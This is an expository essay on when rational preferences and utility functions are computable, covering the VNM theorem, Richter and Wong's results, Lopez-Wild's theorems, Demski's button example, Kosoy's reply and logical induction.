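When B's threshold is one third, an agent can settle every comparison with whole-number arithmetic. A fraction a/b is greater than one third exactly when 3a is greater than b, and the agent is indifferent when 3a equals b. When the threshold is the square root of one half, the agent can use the squaring test, and it is never indifferent between B and a fractional chance of A.

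Calude's slides, *Computing a Glimpse of Randomness*, list π, e, the square root of 2 and all the other "natural" constants of mathematics as computable numbers. They also say that a number is computable exactly when one program can decide whether any given fraction is below it. A threshold is therefore computable exactly when one program can rank B against every fractional chance of A.

The number 1 − Ω is the probability that a machine fed with coin tosses never halts. Lower bounds for Ω give upper bounds for 1 − Ω, so an agent with this threshold can confirm every case in which the lottery is better than B, but not every case in which B is better.

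For some numbers, neither kind of confirmation is always possible. One example is the halting probability of a universal prefix-free machine with an oracle for whether ordinary programs halt. Suppose an ordinary program could list lower bounds that approached this number. For any fraction, a machine with the oracle could then use the oracle to check whether the program would ever list a bound above that fraction, and so compute the number by repeated halving. But no machine with this oracle can compute this number, for the same reason that no ordinary machine can compute Ω. A similar argument shows that no ordinary program can list upper bounds that approach the number.

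| Threshold of B | One program confirms every case where B is better | One program confirms every case where the lottery is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | yes | yes |
| square root of 1/2 | yes | yes |
| Ω | yes | no |
| 1 − Ω | no | yes |
| halting probability with a halting oracle | no | no |

Almost all real numbers are like the last one, in that no program approaches them from above or below. Each number that can be approached this way needs its own program, and there are only countably many programs.

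### The theorem for finitely many outcomes

The link between computable numbers and decidable choices holds for any finite number of outcomes, not just three. Suppose an agent satisfies the VNM axioms and prefers at least one outcome to another. Then its preferences over lotteries with rational probabilities are decidable if and only if every outcome's normalised utility is a computable real number.

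If the preferences are decidable, a program can run the halving search for each outcome, getting its answers from the program that decides the preferences. After k answers, the search has located the utility to within 2^−k.

The other direction takes more work. Suppose that all the normalised utilities are computable and that the agent has to compare lotteries p and q. The difference between their expected utilities is

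D = Σ (p(x) − q(x))u(x),

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. A program can approximate D with smaller and smaller errors. As soon as the approximation is further from zero than its possible error, the program knows which lottery is better. But if D is exactly zero, this never happens and the program runs for ever.

For example, suppose A is worth 1, C is worth 0, B is worth √½ (0.7071…) and a fourth outcome, E, is worth 1 − √½ (0.2928…). A lottery with an even chance of B or E has an expected utility of exactly one half, and so does a lottery with an even chance of A or C. Calculating B and E to more decimal places will bring the computed difference between the two expected utilities closer to zero, but will never prove that it is zero.

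The solution is to give the program the exact rational relations between the utilities in advance. A rational relation is a list of fractions, one for each outcome, such that multiplying each utility by its fraction and adding the results gives zero. In the example, u(B) + u(E) − u(A) = 0 and u(C) = 0 are both rational relations. Adding relations together or multiplying them by fractions produces more relations. With m outcomes, each relation is a list of m fractions, so by linear algebra at most m independent relations generate all the others, and a program can store these in a finite table.

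To compare two lotteries, the program subtracts their probabilities, outcome by outcome. It then checks whether the resulting list is a combination of the stored relations by solving linear equations with exact fractions. If it is, D is zero and the agent is indifferent. Otherwise, D is nonzero, and the program can safely approximate it until the sign is clear. In the example, the differences are 1/2 for B and E, and −1/2 for A and C. This list is half the first relation minus half the second, so the program reports indifference. If the second lottery gave A with a probability of 50.1% instead, the list would not be a combination of the relations. The program would soon find that D is −0.001 and choose the second lottery.

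This proves that a correct program exists but gives no general way to find it, because the programs for the individual utilities may not show how the utilities are related. For example, given any program, B could be worth 1/2 if the program never halts and 1/2 + 2^−(n+1) if it halts at step n. This value is computable, because running the program for more steps gives closer approximations. But B is exactly as good as an even chance of A only if the program never halts.

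In both cases B's value is a fraction, so some simple program ranks all the lotteries correctly. But no procedure can turn every description of this kind into the right ranking program, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. With infinitely many outcomes, one for each program, a single agent could face all these cases at once, and no finite table of relations would be enough.

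## When computable preferences have a computable utility function

With infinitely many outcomes, an agent may be unable to recognise which lotteries tie. Suppose each program in the numbered list has its own outcome, E(n), which is worth 1/2 if program n never halts and 1/2 + 2^−(k+1) if it halts at step k. A is again worth 1 and C is worth 0. One short program can compute all these values to any desired precision, but no program can identify every E(n) that ties with an even chance of A or C.

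The agent can still confirm each of its strict preferences. If E(n) is better than an even chance of A, then program n halts, and running it will eventually show this. Two theorems, one about bundles of goods and one about lotteries, show that under fairly mild conditions, an agent that can confirm all its strict preferences has a computable utility function, even if it can never recognise a tie.

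### Quantities given as programs

In economics, outcomes are often quantities, such as sums of money or litres of milk, that can be any real number. A machine cannot read an endless decimal, but it can read a program that prints, for each k, a fraction within 2^−k of the number. This program is a code for the number, and every computable number has infinitely many codes.

To compare two numbers x and y, a machine runs the code for each to get closer and closer fractions. Suppose the codes print 0.70 for x and 0.71 for y, each with an error of at most 1/128. Either number could still be larger, because x could be as high as 0.7078 and y as low as 0.7022. With an error of at most 1/1,024, they print 0.7071 and 0.7100. Now x is at most 0.7081 and y is at least 0.7090, so y is larger.

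If x and y differ, the errors eventually become small enough to show which is smaller, so "Is x less than y?" is semi-decidable. If x equals y, the possible ranges always overlap, and the machine never gets an answer this way.

Studying the text of the two codes doesn't help in general. The value of E(n) equals 1/2 exactly when program n never halts, so a method that confirmed every true equality would solve the halting problem.

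### Building a utility function without finding ties

*Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand* (Richter and Wong, 1996) applies these ideas to a consumer who ranks bundles of goods. A bundle is a list of quantities, all computable numbers. The consumer's strict preference must be asymmetric, so that x ≻ y rules out y ≻ x. It must also be negatively transitive, which means that if x ≻ z, then any third bundle is worse than x, better than z, or both.

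They call such a preference computable if a single program, given codes for x and y, prints 1 exactly when x ≻ y. The program may run forever when x is not better than y, so "computable" here means that strict preference is semi-decidable. They prove that every computable strict preference has a computable utility function, and that every computable utility function represents a computable strict preference. Since there are no lotteries, these utilities only rank the bundles, and the size of the difference between two utilities has no meaning.

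The preference is easy to get from the utility function. A program approximates the utilities of both options with smaller and smaller error and prints 1 once the first is certain to be higher.

The other direction is harder, because the usual construction requires recognising ties. It goes through a list of bundles and gives each one a fraction between 0 and 1. The first bundle might get 1/2. The second then gets 3/4 if it is better, 1/4 if it is worse, and 1/2 if the consumer is indifferent. But indifference is generally uncomputable. For a consumer who always wants more of a single good, two amounts tie only if they are equal, and no program can confirm every equality. A program that followed the usual construction would never get past the first tie it could not recognise.

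Richter and Wong avoid this by not requiring their program to decide about any particular bundle. The program searches through bundles whose quantities are fractions, testing many of them in parallel. It adds a bundle to a reference list only after confirming that the bundle is strictly better or strictly worse than each one already there. A bundle that ties with a listed one never passes this test, but the search continues because other bundles are being tested at the same time. The finished list contains no ties, and whenever the consumer strictly prefers one bundle to another, some reference bundle lies between them. The program can then pair the reference bundles with the fractions between 0 and 1, preserving their order.

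To compute the utility of a new bundle x, the program searches for reference bundles that it can confirm are better than x and others that it can confirm are worse. If it finds a better one at 0.64 and a worse one at 0.59, the utility of x is between 0.59 and 0.64. The search continues until the two bounds are as close as requested. If x ties with the reference bundle at 0.6, the program can never confirm the tie. But it can still bound the utility of x to within 0.002, because it eventually confirms that x is worse than the bundle at 0.601 and better than the one at 0.599.

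The construction depends on there always being a bundle ranked between x and y when x ≻ y. Suppose there were none. By negative transitivity, every bundle on the line from x to y would be better than y or worse than x, and by assumption none would be both. A program could find out which by waiting for one of the two confirmations. By repeatedly halving the line, it could then compute a bundle z with bundles of both kinds arbitrarily close to it. But z is itself of one kind, and a 1964 theorem by the logician Yiannis Moschovakis implies that all bundles close enough to z are of the same kind. This is a contradiction, so some bundle must be ranked between x and y.

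Moschovakis's theorem also implies that every computable preference is continuous, so if x ≻ y, this still holds after small enough changes to either bundle. This rules out a consumer who ranks bundles by health and uses money only to break ties. If two bundles offer exactly the same health, the consumer prefers the one with more money, but a tiny loss of health in that bundle would reverse the preference. To confirm the original preference, a program would have to confirm that the two health levels, which are real numbers, are equal.

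A computable utility function can lose some of its properties when it is extended to uncomputable quantities. Richter and Wong construct one for two goods in which more of either good is always better, as long as all the quantities are computable. It has only one continuous extension to other quantities, and in that extension there are uncomputable amounts of the second good at which more of the first adds no utility. The consumer's choices among computable bundles do not directly reveal this.

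### The theorem for lotteries

A utility function for lotteries must capture how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order, because the sizes of the gaps affect choices. Lopez-Wild proves a computable version of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in which the outcomes can form a continuum, such as the real line. The fractions form a list of simple points on the line that come as close as we like to every other point. The theorem covers any space with such a list, provided a program can compute the distances between the simple points and the space has no missing limits.

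A simple lottery has finitely many simple outcomes, each with a rational probability. Every other lottery, including one with a normal distribution, is a limit of simple ones. Two lotteries are close if we can turn one into the other by moving a small amount of probability any distance and the rest only a short distance.

Lopez-Wild calls an agent's preference computable continuous if it meets two conditions. First, if one lottery is better than another, every lottery close enough to the better one is also better than the other, and every lottery close enough to the worse one is also worse. Second, given any simple lottery d, one program can list regions that together contain exactly the lotteries strictly better than d, and another can do the same for those strictly worse. Each region consists of a simple lottery and a radius around it. The programs list regions because there are too many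 lotteries to list individually.

The agent whose threshold for B is Ω fails the second condition, because no program can list all the fractional chances of A that are better than B.

The first theorem is that if a computable continuous preference satisfies the VNM axioms, there is a computable function v that ranks all the lotteries and gives each mixture the corresponding average value. In the second theorem, the utility of an outcome is v's value for the lottery that gives that outcome for certain. This utility function is computable, and the agent maximises its expectation. Any other computable utility function for the same preference differs from it only by a computable scale factor and a computable added constant.

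The proof starts with two simple lotteries, R and S, where S is better, and gives R the value 0 and S the value 1. For any fraction q between 0 and 1, the mixture that gives S with probability q and R otherwise has value q. This mixture is also a simple lottery, so programs can list the simple lotteries that are better than it, which have values greater than q, and those that are worse, which have values less than q. Doing this for every q gives upper and lower bounds on the value of any lottery between R and S.

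The proof measures lotteries worse than R by mixing them with S, and lotteries better than S by mixing them with R. A simple lottery D has a value below −1 exactly when an even mixture of D and S is worse than R, and a value above 2 exactly when an even mixture of D and R is better than S. To extend the bounds to lotteries that are not simple, the proof picks simple lotteries with values rising towards q. Any lottery with a value below q is worse than one of these, so the program that lists the lotteries worse than each of them lists every lottery with a value below q.

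For a single outcome B, the halving search tests whether B is better than an even chance of A. If they tie, an agent that can only confirm strict preferences never gets an answer. A safer search tests in parallel whether B is better than a 1/3 chance of A and whether B is worse than a 2/3 chance. At least one of these must be true, and the agent will eventually confirm it. A yes to either test removes a third of the remaining range. This search takes 18 rounds instead of 10 to locate the threshold to within a thousandth, but it never gets stuck on a tie.

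The continuity condition also limits how large utilities can be. An agent that values money in direct proportion to the amount values a 1/n chance of n² dollars at n dollars, so for every n above 1 it prefers this lottery to a guaranteed dollar. As n grows, the lottery approaches a guarantee of nothing, because the chance of winning shrinks to zero. But the agent prefers a guaranteed dollar to nothing, so its preference is not continuous. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this agent if it has to rank all lotteries over unlimited sums, even though its utility function is very easy to compute.

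Lopez-Wild's third theorem, a partial converse, is that a computable utility function produces a computable continuous preference if the space of outcomes is computably compact. A space is computably compact if, whenever a list of regions covers it, a program can find a finite part of the list that also covers it. The set of numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, is computably compact, but the whole real line is not.

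Lopez-Wild says it is an open question whether the converse holds without this condition. It does not hold for every computable utility function, since the agent with unlimited sums of money is a counterexample. But the proof uses compactness only to establish that the utilities are bounded above and below. For bounded utilities, a result by Mathieu Hoyrup and Cristóbal Rojas makes expected utility computable whether or not the space is compact, so the same argument seems to cover every bounded computable utility function.

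### A computable utility function with no computable best option

An agent that can compute the value of every option may still have no best option that it can compute. Richter and Wong credit examples of this to the logician Georg Kreisel, and note that one can construct them by covering the computable numbers with short intervals.

Such an example needs only one good, available in any amount from 0 to 1. We run all programs in parallel, treating each as a possible code for an amount. The first program gets an interval of length 1/4, the second 1/8, the third 1/16, and so on. When a program prints a fraction meant to be within a quarter of its interval's length of the true amount, we centre the interval on that fraction. Every computable amount then lies inside some interval. Some programs are not codes for any amount, but at worst they add extra intervals. The total length is at most 1/2,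 so the intervals leave at least half of the range uncovered, and all the amounts there are uncomputable.

We define the utility of an amount as 1 minus a penalty. For each interval that contains the amount, we add to the penalty the distance from the amount to the interval's nearer end, multiplied by 1/2 for the first interval to appear, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. Intervals that appear late can hardly affect the total, so a program can compute the utility of any computable amount to any desired accuracy.

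Every computable amount has a utility below 1, because it lies inside at least one interval. The uncovered amounts have a utility of exactly 1. Computable amounts lie arbitrarily close to the uncovered ones, so the agent can always find a better computable amount than the one it has, and it never reaches a best one.

This utility function rises and falls infinitely often. Richter and Wong prove that if a computable utility function is instead quasiconcave, it has a computable best bundle for any computable income and positive computable prices. A utility function is quasiconcave if a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two, and economists often assume this about consumers.

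With one good, the proof uses the set of amounts whose utility is within some margin of the highest possible. Quasiconcavity means that these amounts form a single unbroken range. If the range shrinks to a single amount as the margin shrinks, a program can compute that amount. Otherwise, the range always contains some fixed interval, and every fraction in that interval is a best amount. With several goods, in the second case, we can fix the quantity of one good at a suitable fraction and repeat the argument for the others.

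The proof shows that a computable best bundle exists, but it doesn't give a general way to find one because it provides no test for which case holds. If there is only one best bundle at every combination of prices and income, however, a single program can compute that bundle from the prices and income, so the consumer's demand function is computable.

### Choosing the better of two options

For any one pair of options, some program outputs a best one, but the agent needs a single program that works for every pair. For some computable utility functions, no such program exists, even though the agent may take either option when the two are equally good.

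To show this, we change the values of the outcomes E(n) slightly. E(n) is still worth 1/2 if program n never halts. If program n halts at step k having printed "lottery", E(n) is worth 1/2 + 2^−(k+1). If it halts at step k having printed anything else, E(n) is worth 1/2 − 2^−(k+1). All these values are fractions, and one program can compute them to within any given error.

Suppose a choice program always halts and always picks a best option from E(n) and a lottery that gives an even chance of A. We can write a program that uses its own number in the list, m, by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. This program runs the choice program on E(m) and the lottery, prints the pick, and halts. If the pick is the lottery, program m prints "lottery", which makes E(m) worth more than 1/2, so the choice program should have picked E(m). If the pick is E(m), then E(m) is worth less than 1/2, so the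 choice program should have picked the lottery. The choice program picks the worse option in both cases, so no choice program can be right about every pair.

The same argument works with only the outcomes A and C if the lotteries' probabilities can be given as codes. One lottery gives A with probability 1/2, and the other gives A with probability slightly above or below 1/2, depending on what the agent chooses. An agent whose only utilities are 0 and 1 therefore cannot make every such choice, although it can easily compare probabilities given as fractions.

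Alain Lewis proved that a choice function on whole menus can be computably represented without being realisable. His theorem extends to Turing machines a negative result that the political scientist Gerald Kramer had proved for finite automata. The options are points in a bounded, closed and convex region, such as the bundles available to a consumer, and the machine receives them as codes. The agent chooses the options with the highest value under a suitably computable function. Lewis considers lists of menus in which, from some point on, every two menus have options in common. He shows that no program can decide, for every menu and every set of options, whether the agent chooses exactly that set from that menu.

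In a sequel, *Relatively Recursive Rational Choice*, Lewis (1981) argues that even an oracle for the halting problem would not be enough. The task is at least as hard as deciding whether a program halts on only finitely many inputs. Lewis conjectured that it is no harder than this.

Much of this difficulty may come from the codes rather than from choosing. Deciding whether an arbitrary program is a code for a real number is already as hard as Lewis's lower bound, because the program must print a suitable fraction for every margin of error requested. The argument about E(m) is better evidence that choice itself can be uncomputable, because its outcomes have whole numbers as names.

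### Choice within an error, and completeness

The agent can always choose between two options if it accepts a small loss of expected utility, say up to 0.01. It computes the expected utility of each option to within 0.005 and takes the one with the higher estimate. If that option is the worse one, it is worse by at most 0.01, because each estimate is off by at most 0.005.

This works even for the program that made every method of exact choice fail. The agent runs program m for six steps. If it hasn't halted by then, E(m) is within 0.004 of 1/2, and either option is good enough. In Kreisel's problem, too, the agent can find an amount that is almost best. The utilities of two amounts in the example never differ by more than the amounts themselves do. The agent can therefore compute the utility of every hundredth from 0 to 1 to within 0.0025 and choose the amount with the highest estimate, whose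 utility will be at most 0.01 below the maximum. With finer steps and smaller errors, it can get as close to the maximum as it likes, but the amounts it finds need not converge to one it can compute.

Every agent with a utility function satisfies the completeness axiom as long as its expected utilities exist. But an agent that can confirm only strict preferences may be unable to work out whether p ≽ q or q ≽ p. It can refute p ≽ q by confirming that q is strictly better, but when the two tie, it may never confirm either p ≽ q or q ≽ p.

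For the outcomes E(n), the agent can get computable completeness by replacing each utility with a fraction within 0.005 of it, always using the same fraction for the same outcome. It can then use exact arithmetic to rank all lotteries with finitely many outcomes and fractional probabilities. This ranking satisfies all four VNM axioms, and a program can decide every comparison, including ties. Measured by the original utilities, the agent never loses more than 0.01 in expected utility on any choice.

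This doesn't work when outcomes are real quantities, because an agent cannot always recognise that two codes stand for the same amount. Suppose an agent has to choose between a fixed lottery and a guaranteed amount of money between zero and a million dollars. It takes the lottery when the amount is zero and the money when it is a million. Suppose also that its program always halts and that its choice depends only on the amount, whichever code it receives. By repeatedly halving the range, we can compute an amount that has both choices occurring as close to it as we like. But the program halts on this amount too, so by Moschovakis's theorem it must make the same choice for all computable amounts close enough to it. This is a contradiction, so no such program exists.

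So if the agent's program always halts, there must be some amount for which the agent takes the lottery when it reads one code for that amount and the money when it reads another. If the error is small enough, this happens only when the two options are almost equally good, so the agent loses very little. But it undermines the argument that an agent reveals a complete preference by acting, because this agent always acts, yet its choice near the switch can depend on how the amount is written. Its choices are complete over pairs of descriptions, but they don't give a single answer for every pair of options.

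## Utility functions over endless histories

An outcome can also be an endless history, with an entry for every future day. In the simplest case, each entry is 1 if an agent presses a certain button that day and 0 if it doesn't. A program reads such a history one entry at a time and must produce its output after finitely many entries. This limit alone makes some utility functions uncomputable, even though they can be stated in one sentence.

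### Why a computable utility function is continuous

A utility function U over histories is computable if a single program, given any history and any error above zero, prints a fraction within that error of the history's utility and then halts. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) uses an equivalent definition with two programs that read the opening entries of a history. One prints a lower bound on the history's utility and the other prints an upper bound, and both bounds must converge to the utility as the programs read more entries.

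For example, suppose that a press on day t adds 2^−t to the utility. Once a program has read the first ten entries, the later days together can add at most 2^−10, or just under 0.001. The program can therefore stop there and add up what it has read to get within 0.001 of the utility.

Every computable U has a similar property called continuity, which means that histories that agree with a given history for long enough have utilities as close to its utility as we like. Given any history and any error ε, the program halts after finitely many steps, so it reads nothing past some entry n. On any other history with the same first n entries, it goes through the same steps and prints the same fraction. That fraction is within ε of both utilities, so they differ by at most 2ε, and we can choose ε as small as we like.

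If each entry has only finitely many possible values, then for any given error, one n works for every history. Suppose instead that there were no limit on how many entries the program might read before printing an answer. Then there would be infinitely many openings on which it had not yet printed one. Infinitely many of these would start with the same entry, infinitely many of those would have the same second entry, and so on. These entries would form a history on which the program never printed an answer, but a program for U must print one on every history. If the entries are 0s and 1s, there are only 2^n openings of length n, so the program can print at most 2^n different answers, and U is bounded.

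A continuous utility function can still be uncomputable. One example assigns Ω to every history with a press on day 1 and 0 to every other history. This function is continuous because it depends only on the entry for day 1, but it is uncomputable because Ω is an uncomputable number.

### Demski's button

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) describes an agent whose utility is 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. The agent loses nothing by waiting, as long as it eventually presses the button. The example comes from the procrastination paradox, in which an agent always has a reason to put off pressing the button for one more day.

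The obvious program searches the history for a 1 and prints 10 when it finds one, but on the history 0000… it searches forever. No program can compute this utility function, even to within an error of 9. On the history with no press, such a program would have to print a number between −19 and −1 after reading some number n of 0s. If the first press came on day n + 1 instead, the program would read the same n entries and print the same number, but an acceptable answer would now have to be between 1 and 19. The same argument rules out any guaranteed error smaller than 10. A program can achieve an error of 10 by always printing 0, without reading anything.

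A program can still approach the utility from below by starting at −10 and switching to 10 if it reaches a press. As with Ω, the estimate is never too high, but it may be too low, and the program cannot determine whether it is. Demski points out that an agent may not be able to work out whether it will ever press the button by reading its own source code either. This is the same kind of question as whether a program will ever halt.

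Changing how we write histories down doesn't help. We could add a first entry that is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. A program could then get the utility from this entry alone. But a 1 at the front followed by endless 0s would describe no possible history, and no finite amount of reading could rule out this invalid string.

Every code in 0s and 1s has this problem if a program can compute each day's entry from the code. Suppose that every endless string were valid. Take one string that describes a first press on day 1, one for day 2, and so on. Infinitely many of these strings share their first symbol, infinitely many of those share their first two, and so on, and these shared symbols form an endless string. That string describes a history with no press, because each day's entry depends only on a finite opening, which the string shares with strings whose first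 press comes after that day. A program that computes the utility would have to produce its output after reading such an opening, so it would give the same output for this history as for one with a press.

Demski's agent satisfies the VNM axioms, since its utilities are bounded and it ranks lotteries by expected utility. But it violates the stronger continuity condition in Lopez-Wild's theorem, which requires a strict preference to hold after any small enough change to either lottery. The agent values a history with a first press on day 1,000,000 at 10 and a history with no press at −10, even though the two histories are very close.

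Demski uses the example to argue against a view he calls reductive utility, which says that a rational agent's preferences come from a computable function of complete physical descriptions of the world. He acknowledges that a defender of this view could be glad to exclude the button and the paradoxes that such preferences create.

### A reward for waiting

Demski's agent has a best plan, because a press on any day gives it the full 10. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a discontinuous utility function with no best plan. The first press, on day t, earns 1 − 1/t, so it is worth 0.5 on day 2 and 0.99 on day 100. Waiting one more day is always better, but never pressing earns nothing, which ties with pressing on day 1 as the worst outcome.

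If never pressing were worth 1, the function would be continuous, and never pressing would be the best plan. When the entries have finitely many possible values, a continuous utility function always has a best history. To see why, take a sequence of histories whose utilities approach the least upper bound of all utilities. Infinitely many of them share a first entry, infinitely many of those share a second, and so on. These shared entries form a history. However long an opening of it we choose, histories with that opening have utilities as close as we like to the bound. By continuity, its utility must equal the bound.

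With the reward for waiting, the first press comes later and later in the series, so the histories match the history with no press for longer and longer. If the utility function were continuous, the history with no press would have utility 1, but its utility is 0.

Kreisel's example in the previous section had best amounts that no program could compute, whereas here there is no best day. The agent can still come close, since pressing on day 100 gets it within 0.01 of what any plan could earn.

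### Values for events instead of complete histories

An agent rarely has a complete history to evaluate. To choose, it needs expected utilities, which it may be able to compute even if it cannot compute the utility of every history.

Demski's proposal draws on a version of decision theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Their theory assigns probabilities and values to events, such as "the agent presses the button this week", which can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". It doesn't need complete worlds, which would be events that settle every question. Its axioms even assume that every event can be divided further by adding detail.

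The value V of an event must agree with the values of its parts. For any events E and A,

V(E) = [P(E and A) × V(E and A) + P(E and not A) × V(E and not A)] / P(E),

where P is the agent's probability. V(E) is the expected utility of learning that E is true, but the agent does not have to derive it from the utilities of complete worlds.

This approach lets an agent value things it understands without knowing what they are made of. A utility function over complete physical states has to identify a chair, or a conscious being, from the positions of particles. If values attach to events instead, "there is a chair in the room" can have its own value. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

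Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.9 × 2^−t to the first press happening on day t, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These probabilities add up to 0.9, which leaves a probability of 0.1 that no press ever happens. The expected utility is 10 × 0.9 − 10 × 0.1 = 8.

After n days without a press, the days still to come have an original probability of 0.9 × 2^−n, and no press ever still has 0.1. The chance of a press at some point is therefore

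0.9 × 2^−n / (0.9 × 2^−n + 0.1) = 9 / (9 + 2^n),

and the expected utility is 20 times this chance, minus 10.

| Days without a press | Chance of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/10 = 0.9 | 8.00 |
| 5 | 9/41 ≈ 0.2195 | −5.61 |
| 10 | 9/1,033 ≈ 0.0087 | −9.83 |

The numbers satisfy the averaging rule. At the start, the agent assigns probability 0.871875 to a press within five days, which is worth 10, and 0.128125 to no press in that time, which is worth about −5.61. Their probability-weighted average is 8.

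The calculation always finishes because the agent only needs a formula for how much probability remains, and doesn't have to search an endless history for a press. In the terms of the second section, the agent cannot calculate its utility function, but it can match the function exactly for any two options whose chances of a press it knows as fractions, by preferring the option with the higher chance.

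If the agent controls the button, it will press at once, because pressing today guarantees 10 and waiting is worth less if there is any chance that it never presses. Demski offers a similar calculation only to show how an agent can update such preferences consistently, and doesn't claim to solve the procrastination paradox.

Ordinary expected utility theory gives the same numbers, with U as an uncomputable function of histories and the agent's beliefs as probabilities over histories. The expectation is therefore computable even without attaching values to events. Attaching them makes a philosophical contribution, because if the values of events are fundamental, an agent doesn't need a program that evaluates complete histories.

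### When the expectation is uncomputable too

Whether an agent can compute the expectation depends on its beliefs. Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Demski's post in the *2020 Review* of the online forum LessWrong, gives a case where the agent cannot compute it. Before day 1, coin tosses pick a program for a universal prefix-free machine. A device then runs the program one step a day and presses the button if the program halts.

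The agent can compute the chance of a press on any given day. The machine reads at most n bits in n steps, so the agent can try every sequence of n bits and add up the probabilities of those that make the machine halt at step n. But the chance that a press ever happens is the chance that a random program halts, which is Ω. So the expected utility is 20Ω − 10, which is uncomputable. Calude and colleagues found the first 64 bits of Ω for one machine, and for that machine the expected utility is about −9.8425.

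The problem remains even if the agent waits for evidence. The agent can compute exactly the chance Ω(n) that the program halts within n steps. After n days without a press, the chance of a later press is (Ω − Ω(n)) / (1 − Ω(n)). If the agent could compute this number on any day, it could solve the formula for Ω.

Both sets of beliefs give each day a computable chance of a press, but they differ in what the agent can work out about the days it has not yet added up. In the case with 0.9, the first ten days leave out exactly 0.9 × 2^−10, or about 0.0009. For the random program, no computable limit on how much the first n days leave out shrinks to zero as n grows. If the daily chances are computable, their total is computable exactly when a program can work out how many days to add up to get within any given error.

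Kosoy's agent resembles the one that valued B at Ω, because it cannot settle every choice between the device and a lottery. But its utilities are only 10 and −10, so the uncomputable number comes entirely from its beliefs about the button. The VNM theorem takes the probabilities of each lottery as given, but an agent that has to work them out itself can face uncomputable choices even when its values are simple.

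Kosoy asks how often a utility function will be uncomputable while all the relevant expectations are computable. This happens easily for an agent that expects any press to come within a known time, or that knows how fast the chance of a later press shrinks. It doesn't happen for an agent that takes every program seriously as an explanation of what it sees. Kosoy also objects that Demski doesn't specify the language in which the agent states its propositions, or how it revises their values after an observation. Finally, Kosoy doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and thinks theorists should understand the computable case properly before generalising it.

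### What logical induction guarantees

To follow the Jeffrey-Bolker rules, an agent must keep all its probabilities and values consistent, which may require it to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. Demski therefore prefers a weaker standard from *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues about how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted.

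The standard treats probabilities as prices. Each day, the reasoner sets prices between 0 and 1 for shares in various sentences, and traders buy and sell at those prices. A share pays 1 if its sentence is true. A computer program gradually lists the theorems of some mathematical theory. Roughly speaking, a trader exploits the prices if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, where a gain or loss counts as possible if the theorems listed so far do not rule it out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short account of logical induction, defines prices as meeting the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. For every such list of theorems, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion.

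The proof in *Logical Induction* constructs these prices. For any one trader, one can find prices at which that trader makes no trades. The construction combines the trades of more and more traders into those of a single "supertrader" and each day sets prices at which the supertrader makes no trades.

The price of the sentence "this program halts" goes to 1 if the program halts, because a proof eventually appears on the list. It goes to 0 if the theory can prove that the program never halts. But some programs run for ever without the theory being able to prove it, and for these the price settles above 0. If it went to 0, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on, spending less than 1 in total. Since the theory never refutes the sentence, the trader's possible gains would have no limit, and it would exploit the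 prices.

The same argument shows what happens in Kosoy's case if the theory proves only true statements. The theory can prove every rational lower bound on Ω but, since Ω is uncomputable, not every rational upper bound. So for some rational number above Ω, the theory can never rule out that Ω is at least that high, and the probability a logical inductor gives this stays above zero even in the limit. In the limit, the inductor gives no probability to values below Ω. Its estimates of Ω therefore converge to a number above Ω, and the agent values the device too highly however long it thinks.

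Demski notes that when delay brings no benefit, an agent using logical induction presses the button if it has any doubt that it will press later. But the agent may wait forever if delay does bring a benefit. Suppose a first press on day t is worth 2^t and never pressing is worth 0. On day 10, pressing is worth 1,024. If the agent is 60% confident that it will press on some later day, waiting is worth at least 0.6 × 2,048, or about 1,229. An agent that stays 60% confident will value waiting above pressing every day, so it never presses.

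The doubling prize makes this mistake easy. If the reward for pressing on day t is instead bounded at 1 − 1/t, waiting that day is worthwhile only if the agent's confidence that it will press later is above 1 − 1/t. To wait forever, the agent would have to become almost certain that it would eventually press.

Logical induction allows an agent to believe that it will stop waiting, even when it never will. Demski compares this to believing in nonstandard numbers, which are infinitely large numbers that the usual axioms of arithmetic cannot rule out. "I press the button on some day" can be consistent with everything the agent can prove, even though the agent never presses it on a day with an ordinary number. He accepts that people might object strongly if an AI system they built behaved like this, and he leaves open how they could give it feedback to prevent the mistake.

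In a later comment, Demski says that the post conflated three points and set up a false dichotomy for illustration. The first point is that beliefs can attach directly to events, and the second is that values can too. The third is that an uncomputable utility function looks strange if an agent applies it to worlds, but much less strange if it is only the function that would justify the agent's expectations about events. Kosoy's example is compatible with all three points, but it shows that an agent cannot always compute those expectations, even if it stops trying to evaluate complete histories.

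### Computable utilities with no expected value

In the opposite problem, an agent can compute the utility of every outcome, but its expected utilities do not exist. De Blanc (2007) proved this in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* for an agent that feeds a whole number into an unknown environment and gets a whole number back. The agent has a utility for each number it might get. It has already tried finitely many inputs, and it gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results.

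The probabilities need not be computable, but they must not shrink too fast. Some program must compute a positive lower bound on the probability of each hypothesis. For example, the agent might give the function computed by the nth program a probability of at least 2^−n times a positive constant. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction uses probabilities of this general kind, with more weight on hypotheses with shorter programs.

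The proof relies on how large the outputs of short programs can be. For a fixed input that the agent hasn't tried, let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints. No computable function F can be greater than B for every n. If one were, we could write a program that used its own number in the list, m, and printed F(m) on every input. Then B(m) would be at least F(m), a contradiction. A computable function can't stay above B from some point on either, because adding a large enough constant would put it above B everywhere. So B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

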